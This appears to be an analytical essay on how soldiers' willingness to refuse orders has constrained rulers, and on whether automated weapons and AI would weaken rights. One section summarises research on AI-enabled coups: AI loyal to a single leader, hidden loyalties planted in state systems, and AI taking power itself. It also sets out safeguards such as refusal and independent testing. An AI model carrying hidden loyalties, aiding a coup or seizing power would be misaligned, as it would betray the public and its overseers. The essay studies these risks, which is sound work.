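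Armies have refused to use force against citizens in various ways. East Germany's army stayed in its barracks in 1989. In Tunisia in 2011, smiling soldiers climbed out of their armored vehicles to take pictures with demonstrators. Senior commanders there also allegedly refused President Ben Ali's orders to attack, according to Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017).

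Soldiers can also pretend to obey, for instance by arriving late or acting as if they misunderstood their orders. Dawson College quotes the Serbian organizer Ivan Marovic: "Insubordination is easy to punish, but incompetence is not." Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that peaceful campaigns made such shirking and open criticism of the regime more likely. Soldiers were more likely to desert or change sides when the campaign was violent.

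One man's refusal rarely stops an army. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian declined to lead China's 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and his army advanced under other officers.

Rulers have long looked for more obedient forces. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy, which governs a mostly Shia population, recruited many of its police and soldiers from Sunni communities abroad, and its forces put down the protests of 2011. Other rulers split their forces into rival units that watch one another, mainly to prevent coups. But Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that security forces were more likely to defect where the ruler had used a broad set of such measures. Dworschak found that the reason for the split matters, since forces that a government had divided so that each could specialize were less likely to defect.

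Machines such as drones would give rulers another way around the problem of soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd, which they might do because they have relatives in it or fear a trial after the regime falls. Someone still has to send the machines, and even in Ukraine's attacks without infantry, people steered the robots by remote control. Operators can refuse or shirk too, but a ruler could pick a few hundred very loyal ones instead of relying on tens of thousands of conscripts.

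Automated policing might make a difference even before the army is called in. Each of the 40 crises reached the army because the police had failed. A government whose machines could break up any crowd might never have to depend on its soldiers' willingness to shoot.

### Better weapons and fewer democracies

The best statistical evidence on cheaper repression concerns older weapons. *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) uses data on 29 military technologies that a government could use against its own people, from muskets to combat helicopters. It finds that these weapons spread from Western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did. Rulers could therefore acquire tanks before their countries had a large middle class to demand the vote.

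Modern weapons can do far more harm to a crowd than those of two centuries ago. The University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* notes that a skilled soldier in the early nineteenth century could fire a musket two or three times a minute and might hit something 75 meters away. During the Arab Spring, Syria's government used helicopters against protesters.

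The data cover 169 countries from 1820 to 2010, and a country's score is based on how many of the technologies it has adopted. A simple comparison of scores could mislead, because rulers determined to resist democracy may buy more weapons. So Hariri and Wingender predicted each country's arsenal from what other countries had adopted, giving more weight to those nearby. A country whose neighbors have tanks will probably get tanks too, whether or not its ruler is determined to resist democracy.

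*The Perils of Modern Arms*, by Hariri and Wingender, estimates that the chance of a democratic transition is about 1.3 percentage points a year lower in the best-armed autocracies than in the worst-armed. It also finds that autocracies with more advanced weapons than the median were half as likely to democratize as the others, after allowing for income per head. Over twenty years, a yearly chance of 2.6 percent, a figure invented for illustration, adds up to 41 percent, while a yearly chance of 1.3 percent adds up to 23 percent.

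In *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*, Hariri and Wingender (2025) found that in autocracies with less advanced weapons, the start of popular resistance raised the chance of democratization a year later by 15 percentage points. In better-armed autocracies, the effect was small and not statistically significant. Most of the gap between the two groups arose before the Second World War and after 1989, so the relationship may have been different during the Cold War.

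Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the original analysis. They gave older weapons less weight and left out one country, decade or region at a time, and the main results held. They were less sure about the step that separates cause from effect, which works only if nearby countries' weapons affect a country's politics only through its own arsenal. But the predicted arsenals were also related to income per head and to wars. When they shuffled the predictions 1,000 times, only one shuffle gave as strong a link with income as the real data, and only 21 gave as strong a link with wars between states. Richer or more warlike surroundings might therefore explain part of the result, though they describe this test as limited.

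*Jumping the Gun* is about repression, the fourth condition. In a 2024 companion paper on the third, Hariri and Wingender argue that modern weapons made mass armies obsolete and so reduced the pressure on governments to trade concessions for taxes and conscripts. The two effects are hard to tell apart in practice because a tank that scatters a crowd also replaces infantry.

Better weapons made every kind of regime change less likely except military coups, perhaps because weapons such as tanks protect a ruler from crowds but not from the soldiers who operate them. Hariri and Wingender note that advanced weapons let a small loyal force hold off a large unarmed crowd. The ruler still needs that force, however. They also cite the political scientist Adam Przeworski's complaint that nobody knows why people with guns obey people without them. With fully autonomous weapons, a ruler might no longer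 depend on soldiers' obedience.

### Taking power with few helpers

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) in effect starts from Tilly's point about factions. Anyone who wanted to seize a state has needed some people to act and many more to go along. A head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could try it with very few people if machines did the work of soldiers and officials.

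Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers. AI systems might be loyal to a particular leader instead of to the law. Someone might build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government and the army later adopt, or a small group might have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's.

They propose that AI systems should refuse to help with a coup, and that developers' rules and government contracts should require this. Independent teams should test the systems for hidden loyalties. Several institutions should have access to the most capable AI, and legislatures should know enough to oversee the companies that make it. Armed forces should buy from more than one supplier, and no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

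The limit on what one person can direct comes closest to replacing the soldiers' refusal, because a plotter would again need other people to agree. Refusal by machines could even work better than refusal by soldiers did, since armies have often fired on protesters. But most of these safeguards target people who break the law to gain power. A government already in office can pass a law against demonstrations, and a machine that follows the law will enforce it. The government can also drop the safeguards later, unless someone with independent power stops it.

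A plotter would also have to trust the machines. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented that someone who seized power this way would have few humans left to control the AI, which might then take power for itself. That risk might discourage a cautious plotter, but Milan hired Francesco Sforza despite the example of earlier mercenary captains, and he later seized the city.

### What force can collect

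One commenter under *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that defeating people is easier than convincing them that the government is legitimate, and that an occupier who fails to convince them gets almost nothing out of a modern economy. The commenter sees mass protest as the beginning of the same struggle. A government that will neither make concessions nor tolerate the protesters has to use violence, and may end up occupying its own cities. By the commenter's guess, governments lose such contests 5 to 20 percent of the time, which is a large risk when a concession would be enough.

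This argument is about how much unwilling people produce, which is separate from the cost of forcing them. In an invented example, a willing population pays a ruler 100 in taxes in return for concessions that cost him 30. An unwilling population pays only 60, because people hide income, work slowly or leave.

| | Taxes | Cost of force | Cost of concessions | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
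| Bargaining | 100 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Force with soldiers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Force with machines | 60 | 5 | 0 | 55 |
| Force with machines and close surveillance | 80 | 5 | 0 | 75 |

Cheap force weakens taxpayers' bargaining position. With soldiers, the ruler would concede up to 80 before turning to force, but with machines he would concede only up to 45. Cheap force alone does not end the bargain, because force would bring him 55 and bargaining brings him 70. He stops bargaining in the last row, where surveillance lets him collect half of what people had kept from him.

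A lot therefore depends on information, which police and occupying armies used to get from people willing to talk. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants in 1989, in a country of 16 million. AI can now read messages and search camera footage, work that once required many of those people, so the reply's point about information is probably its weakest. But the East German government fell even though it had excellent information and its agents were monitoring the protests, because its leaders were not prepared to use the army against the crowds.

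Willing work is harder to get through surveillance. A camera can show that an engineer is at her desk, but not whether she is trying. Still, people often do useful work for governments they hate. Germany took roughly a third of France's output during the occupation of 1940–44, largely through French firms, officials and police who kept doing their jobs. Few French people thought German rule legitimate, but they had families to feed and resistance was dangerous. The commenter is right that an occupier needs cooperation, but seems to overestimate how much of it must be sincere.

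### Drones in other hands

Cheap drones might make it harder again for states to use force against their citizens, because citizens could use drones too. *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, in The New Atlantis, uses two attacks from June 2025 to show that distance now gives little protection. Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in cargo trucks and hit bombers as far away as Siberia, and Israel launched drones from inside Iran against its air defenses. States carried out both attacks, but according to the essay, rebels and other small groups are likely to use similar methods against targets such as power substations, especially in countries with weak governments.

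Burilkov points out in *The democratisation of asymmetry* that only powerful militaries used to have precision-guided missiles, but militias such as the Houthis in Yemen now have them too. However, Iran backs the Houthis, and most citizens with a grievance have no such support.

Myanmar is a closer test. After the army took power in 2021, its opponents built drones from commercial parts and used them to help capture many bases. The army then acquired more drones and jammers, and in 2025 it retook several towns. The opposition's drones made the country much harder to rule for a time, but the army could buy the same technology and had more money.

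Drones are also more useful for sabotage than for bargaining. A few people with drones can black out a city, but they can't promise that everyone else with a drone will stop if the government makes a concession, so the government has less reason to make one. Protesters who turn violent also lose an advantage that peaceful crowds have had. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) reports that violent uprisings last about two and a half times as long as peaceful ones, and that security forces are much more likely to defect from a ruler who faces peaceful protest. If machines replaced those forces, protesters would have less to gain from staying peaceful.

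The New Atlantis expects strong states to respond to drones by hardening borders and constantly monitoring communications, and to present these measures as protecting the public. A government might then use the existence of privately owned drones to justify surveillance that makes everyone else easier to tax.

### If the state does not need the work

The argument from consent assumes that the ruler wants something from the people he rules. Another commenter under *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* replies that a state with robots to guard its mines and build more robots doesn't need to persuade anybody. The first commenter accepts this only if the state is willing to kill or expel the local people, so the dispute depends on whether a state would be willing to do that.

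In the 1830s the United States wanted the Cherokee's land and had little use for their labor or taxes. The Cherokee had a written constitution and a newspaper, and in 1832 they won a case in the Supreme Court. But in 1838 about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen began to remove some 16,000 of them, and perhaps 4,000 died in camps or on the way west. The removal required thousands of men who could have refused to take part, and an automated force would need far fewer.

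Suppose the ruler in the table gets all his revenue from machines. His income no longer depends on his subjects' willingness to work or on what he knows about their incomes. Concessions cost him 30 and force costs him 5, so he uses force unless resistance would add more than 25 to its cost. Sabotage could add that much, so the reply about drones still partly holds. But a few mines and data centers are easier to guard than a whole economy, and a ruler who feared sabotage might clear people from the area around them instead of granting anyone rights.

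Divided control of the machines would survive better, because it does not depend on anyone's labor. If several institutions each commanded part of the force, none could easily turn it on the population while the others objected. But the other institutions would need a reason to object. The barons who restrained King John had their own lands and privileges to protect, and Magna Carta gave most of its protections to free men when a large share of the English were serfs.

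## What happened to rights after mass armies shrank

Many rich democracies ended conscription between the 1960s and the 2000s. They still relied on human soldiers, police and taxpayers, so the change was much smaller than a switch to an automated army would be. But their governments no longer needed young men to accept compulsory service, so those men lost whatever leverage conscription had given them. If the fifth condition, persistence, holds, the rights that conscripts helped to win should have survived.

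### Three countries without a draft

The United States ended its draft in 1973. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and had released them all by 1963. France began to phase out conscription in 1996, and its last conscripts went home in 2001. The table gives approximate numbers of full-time military personnel and their share of the population.

| | Before | Just after | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
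| United States | 3.5 million in 1968 (1.8%) | 2.1 million in 1975 (1.0%) | 1.3 million (0.4%) |
| Britain | 690,000 in 1957 (1.3%) | 425,000 in 1965 (0.8%) | 140,000 (0.2%) |
| France, without gendarmes | 400,000 in 1996 (0.7%) | 260,000 in 2002 (0.4%) | 200,000 (0.3%) |

The Russell Sage Foundation's *The Conscription of Wealth*, a summary of research on war and taxes, puts the threshold for mass mobilization at 2 percent of the population in the military. All three countries fell below that level some time before they gave up conscription. Britain last exceeded it in the late 1940s, the United States during the Korean War and France during the Algerian War.

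Whichever date we use, none of the three took the vote away from the people it no longer conscripted. Britain lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969, nine years after the last call-up. The United States did the same in 1971, when campaigners argued that a man old enough to fight was old enough to vote. Two years later the draft ended and the argument lost most of its force, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. By then their right to vote was in the Constitution, and three-quarters of the states would have had to agree to remove it.

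Democracy also spread while armies were shrinking. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey of the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, counts 36 democracies in 1975 and 95 at the peak in 2016. But many of the new democracies still had conscripts, which weakens this as evidence that rights persist after mass armies shrink. In Portugal, where the wave began in 1974, officers of a conscript army overthrew the dictatorship because they were tired of fighting colonial wars. Spain, Poland and Hungary also became democracies before they ended conscription.

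A much older American case ended worse. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army during the Civil War, and in 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race. By then the army had shrunk from about a million men to fewer than 40,000. In 1877 the federal government stopped using troops to protect Republican governments in the South. White Southerners had already used violence to keep Black men from voting, and starting in 1890 Southern states added poll taxes and literacy tests. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

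The Fifteenth Amendment was in force the whole time. Black men in the North kept the vote even though the government no longer needed them as soldiers, so the smaller army cannot be the whole explanation. In the South, powerful people wanted to take the vote away, and nobody with enough power was willing to stop them. Most Black Southerners could not vote again until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

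### Taxes on the rich

High taxes on the rich have not lasted as well as the vote. Scheve and Stasavage (2015), in *Taxing the Rich*, collected top income tax rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013 and analyzed them at five-year intervals. They estimate that mass mobilization for war raised a country's top rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, depending on the method. They found no evidence that giving more men the vote raised it. They found the same pattern for inheritance taxes, both in the book and in their earlier article *Democracy, War, and Wealth*.

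The First World War had the largest effect on top tax rates. The average top rate rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920 in countries that mobilized, but only from 10 to 17 percent in other countries, according to Hemel's *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's 2016 book.

Scheve and Stasavage think mass mobilization gave people a new argument about fairness, that a state that conscripted young men should also take wealth from those who stayed at home. Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax bill in July. In Britain's parliament, arguments that higher taxes would make up for some other unfairness rose from less than 6 percent of tax fairness claims before the war to 62 percent during it.

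Hemel doubts that fairness explains the size of the increase in top tax rates, since the soldiers' sacrifice could have justified higher taxes on everyone at home. He suggests that poor and middle-class people had more bargaining power because they had the young men the state needed, which is close to Tilly's account. Mobilization raised top rates more in countries with competitive elections, where conscripts' families could vote for the taxes. This gives the bargaining explanation some support, though the size of the difference varies a lot between methods.

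In one version of Scheve and Stasavage's estimate, which relates each country's top tax rate to its rate five years earlier, about 79 percent of any increase carries over from one five-year period to the next. A 15-point increase would therefore shrink to about 7 points after fifteen years (15 × 0.79³) and to less than 4 after thirty. Juliana Londoño Vélez, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), also found that the effect outlasted the war.

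In practice, top income tax rates stayed high for longer than this and then fell quickly. The American top rate was above 90 percent for a decade after the Korean War, 70 percent in the 1970s and 28 percent by 1988. The end of conscription did not trigger the cuts. Britain still taxed the highest earnings at 83 percent in 1978, fifteen years after its last conscript left service, but at only 40 percent ten years later. France cut its top rate from 65 to about 57 percent in the 1980s, while it was still conscripting.

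Scheve and Stasavage attribute the cuts in top tax rates in the 1980s to the fading of the argument that the rich should pay more to make up for the sacrifices others made in war. They doubt that fears about growth explain the cuts, because politicians had warned that high taxes would harm growth long before the 1980s. They also reject the free movement of money abroad as the cause, because countries that allowed it did not have lower top rates on personal income. Hemel objects that nobody has explained why the rates stayed so high until the 1980s. Many of the middle-aged men who paid them in the 1960s had fought in the Second World War, so the tax was hardly making up for a sacrifice they had avoided.

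The fairness and bargaining arguments both imply that an army of machines would give governments less reason to tax the rich heavily. Scheve told Stanford News, in *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, that he did not expect the old rates to return because drones and professional soldiers were more likely to fight future wars. But part of the increase has lasted for a century. Top income tax rates never exceeded 10 percent before 1914, and the top American rate is now 37 percent.

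Concessions probably last longer when they are harder to undo. A legislature can cut a tax rate in an ordinary budget, and the people who gain are few, rich and well organized. Taking the vote from millions of people is much more visible and gives all of them a reason to resist.

### Wars that few people pay for

Citizens can keep their rights and still have less influence over war. In *The Modern State*, a chapter in a 2021 Brookings book, Kreps and Rao start from Tilly and argue that drafts and war taxes gave the public a reason to watch a war closely and press for it to end. They date this public involvement to roughly 1850–1950. Earlier governments relied more on loans and on taxes on goods, which people noticed less. Adam Smith complained that people far from the fighting enjoyed reading about it in the newspapers and were disappointed when peace came.

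In August 1950, 70 percent of Americans told Gallup that they would pay more tax for military operations. The United States paid the full cost of the Korean War from taxes, but support for further increases collapsed once the war became a stalemate. President Lyndon Johnson avoided a meaningful war tax for Vietnam until 1968 because he feared that a debate about the war's cost would give Congress a reason to cut his social programs. His 10 percent surcharge was the last American war tax. In 2009, three House Democrats proposed one for Afghanistan, but members of both parties opposed it.

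After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush encouraged Americans to go to work and travel as usual. Tankel, Dworkin and colleagues point out in *Book Review Roundtable* (2019) that the government also did not ask them to pay for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Kreps and Rao are not surprised that these became the longest wars in American history.

Vietnam makes me doubt that drafts and taxes shorten wars as reliably as this suggests. American ground troops fought there for about eight years with a draft and, eventually, a war tax. Kreps and Rao say that the effect of taxes on the pace of a war is hard to determine. Voters also punished the governing party over Iraq in the 2006 elections, although few of them had served there and none had paid a special tax. Still, a president who borrows the money and sends volunteers needs much less from the public at the start. An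 automated army would reduce that need further.

### Whether democracy can outlast the mass army

In *Forged Through Fire* (2017), Ferejohn and Rosenbluth ask whether democracy can survive when armies need few people. They define modern democracy as votes for everyone combined with secure property. In their account, only wars that required both manpower and money brought the poor and the rich into one coalition. As long as kings could buy armies, they wrote, "blood did not buy voting rights" (quoted in Brooks's review, *Democracy Is Dependent on War*).

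They argue that democracy can survive but has lost one of its main supports. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Forged Through Fire* (2017), they write that war "has stopped functioning as a democratizing force." They put their hope in prosperity, tolerance and pluralism, according to NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*. Ferejohn adds there that a government could depend on its people for things other than war, but he worries that democracy will atrophy if nothing takes war's place.

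The book's description makes a stronger claim, that democracy "quickly disintegrated" when elites no longer needed citizens for defense. Ancient Athens is a poor example, because a foreign conqueror ended its democracy, not a local elite that no longer needed citizens to row its warships. Macedonia defeated the Athenian fleet in 322 BC and took citizenship from the poor. Rome fits better. By the time of Augustus, long-serving professionals had replaced its citizen levies, and in AD 14 his successor Tiberius moved the election of magistrates from the popular assemblies to the Senate. But soldiers loyal to their own generals had already destroyed the Republic in civil wars. The change in who controlled the army probably did more damage than the drop in the number of citizens serving in it.

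Prosperity and tolerance may help democracy survive, but they do not give citizens anything to withhold from their government. Ferejohn argues that rights last only if governments need their citizens for something. If he is right, the modern democracies that gave up conscription must have continued to need their citizens in other ways.

### Why the vote survived

There are at least four possible explanations for why the vote survived the end of conscription. They imply much the same about the past fifty years but different things about automation.

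| Why rights survived | If machines only do the fighting | If machines also do nearly all paid work | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments still needed taxpayers | Rights last | Rights weaken as taxes on wages dry up | Rights weaken where revenue stops coming from the public |
| Courts, parties and officials defended the rules | Rights last | Rights last if those institutions stay independent | Strong institutions protect rights whatever the source of revenue |
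| Governments might need a mass army again | Rights weaken, unless the machines might run out | Rights weaken for the same reason | Rights are safer in countries that expect to need many soldiers |
| Citizens came to value rights for their own sake | Rights last | Rights last only if citizens can still act together | People reject leaders who break the rules, even leaders they like |

The possible return of the mass army is the weakest of these explanations, although governments do keep that option open and several in Europe have used it since 2024. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948, and Iceland has had none since independence, yet Nord and colleagues class both as liberal democracies, their highest category. Neither government has kept its people's rights in order to draft them later, though both have relied on stronger countries for protection, and Costa Rica also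 got rid of the soldiers who might have staged a coup.

Governments' dependence on taxpayers better explains why rights lasted after mass armies shrank. Income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of the average rich country's tax revenue, and both depend mainly on people having jobs. Governments that ended conscription therefore still had a strong reason to keep the public cooperative. So did Costa Rica and Iceland, which have no standing armies.

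Countries with large natural resources help separate this explanation from the others. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and still has one of the three highest democracy scores in the world. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades while oil paid for much of its government, but it is now an autocracy. Botswana had no army until 1977, and diamonds have often supplied a third or more of its revenue, yet it has held multiparty elections since independence. In 2024 its governing party lost power for the first time.

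Norway and Botswana suggest that institutions can protect rights even when the government has income from sources other than taxes. But Norway still taxes its people heavily, so its government still depends on them. Under full automation, a government might collect almost nothing from wages, and neither country has reached that point. A country that used AI revenue to abolish most taxes on its people, and kept free elections for a generation, would be much better evidence that institutions can protect rights.

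In South Korea, institutions and citizens worked together to end martial law. After President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it in December 2024, members of parliament climbed fences to reach the chamber and voted within hours to lift it. Crowds gathered outside, many soldiers were slow to act, and the Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office. An automated force might not have hesitated as those soldiers did. South Korea also has a mass conscript army and a dangerous neighbor, so its recovery is compatible with every explanation in the table.

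However, institutions often fail. Of the 44 countries that Nord and colleagues now list as becoming less democratic, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those have become autocracies. The list leaves out countries that have recovered, such as South Korea, and countries where the decline has ended in a stable autocracy, such as Turkey, so 15 in 28 is not the chance that a declining democracy will fail. Von Knebel cites an estimate that only a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once such a decline has begun.

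The evidence that citizens value rights for their own sake is mixed. South Koreans went out at night to protect their parliament. But Mexico's governing party won a second presidential election while the country's democracy score was falling, and President Javier Milei's coalition won Argentina's 2025 midterm elections. Voters in both countries may disagree with V-Dem's scores, or may care more about jobs and prices. Even people who value their rights need some way to defend them, and in an automated economy a strike would achieve little.

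### Democratic decline since 2016

Nord and colleagues counted 87 democracies at the end of 2025, eight fewer than in 2016, and 92 autocracies. The number of people with democratic rights fell much faster over the same years, from 3.9 billion to 2.2 billion, according to Our World in Data. If rights slowly weaken once a state no longer needs soldiers, these declines might be the delayed effect of smaller armies.

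We can compare Nord and colleagues' list with the history of conscription, although they do not measure army size. The table gives the ten largest current declines that did not follow a recent period of democratization. V-Dem's index of liberal democracy runs from 0 to 1.

| Country | Start of decline | Change in index | Conscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2009 | –0.45 | Ended in 2004 |
| Serbia | 2009 | –0.31 | Ended in 2011 |
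| India | 2008 | –0.31 | None since independence |
| United States | 2023 | –0.22 | Ended in 1973 |
| Mexico | 2019 | –0.21 | Lottery, with short training |
| Peru | 2020 | –0.20 | Ended in 1999 |
| Greece | 2019 | –0.20 | Still in force |
| Slovakia | 2022 | –0.19 | Ended in 2005 |
| Argentina | 2023 | –0.17 | Ended in 1994 |
| Kuwait | 2023 | –0.17 | Restored in 2017 |

Seven of the ten have no conscription, but neither do most countries in the world. The declines also don't line up well with the end of conscription. Serbia's began before it ended conscription, Hungary's five years after, and that of the United States fifty years after. Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands also ended conscription, but none is among the 44 countries in decline. India accounts for most of the fall in the number of people with democratic rights, because V-Dem reclassified it as an autocracy and it has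 about 1.4 billion people. Its army has been all-volunteer since independence.

Large armies have not protected democracy either. Eritrea, where national service can last indefinitely, and North Korea, which conscripts men for many years, score among the lowest in the world. Ukraine needs soldiers more urgently than any other country in Europe, yet it is on the list of 44. It put off national elections under martial law after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. War can make a government need its people more and also give it a reason to suspend their rights.

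In the United States, the index has fallen back to its level of 1965, when the country had a draft and about 2.7 million people on active duty. The problems were different then, because many Black Southerners still could not vote. Nord and colleagues find that American elections were largely unaffected in 2025, but Congress's power to restrain the president fell to its lowest level in over a century. That sounds like the loss of public control that worried Kreps and Rao, but most of the fall happened within one year, and the army did not shrink suddenly that year.

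These scores rest on experts' judgments, and the comparison is too crude to rule out a slow effect. A better test would follow the share of each country's people in uniform over several decades and check whether rights weakened more where that share fell most, after allowing for income and the source of government revenue. Supporters of the theory would also have to say in advance how long rights should take to weaken, because otherwise they could count a decline in any year as support.
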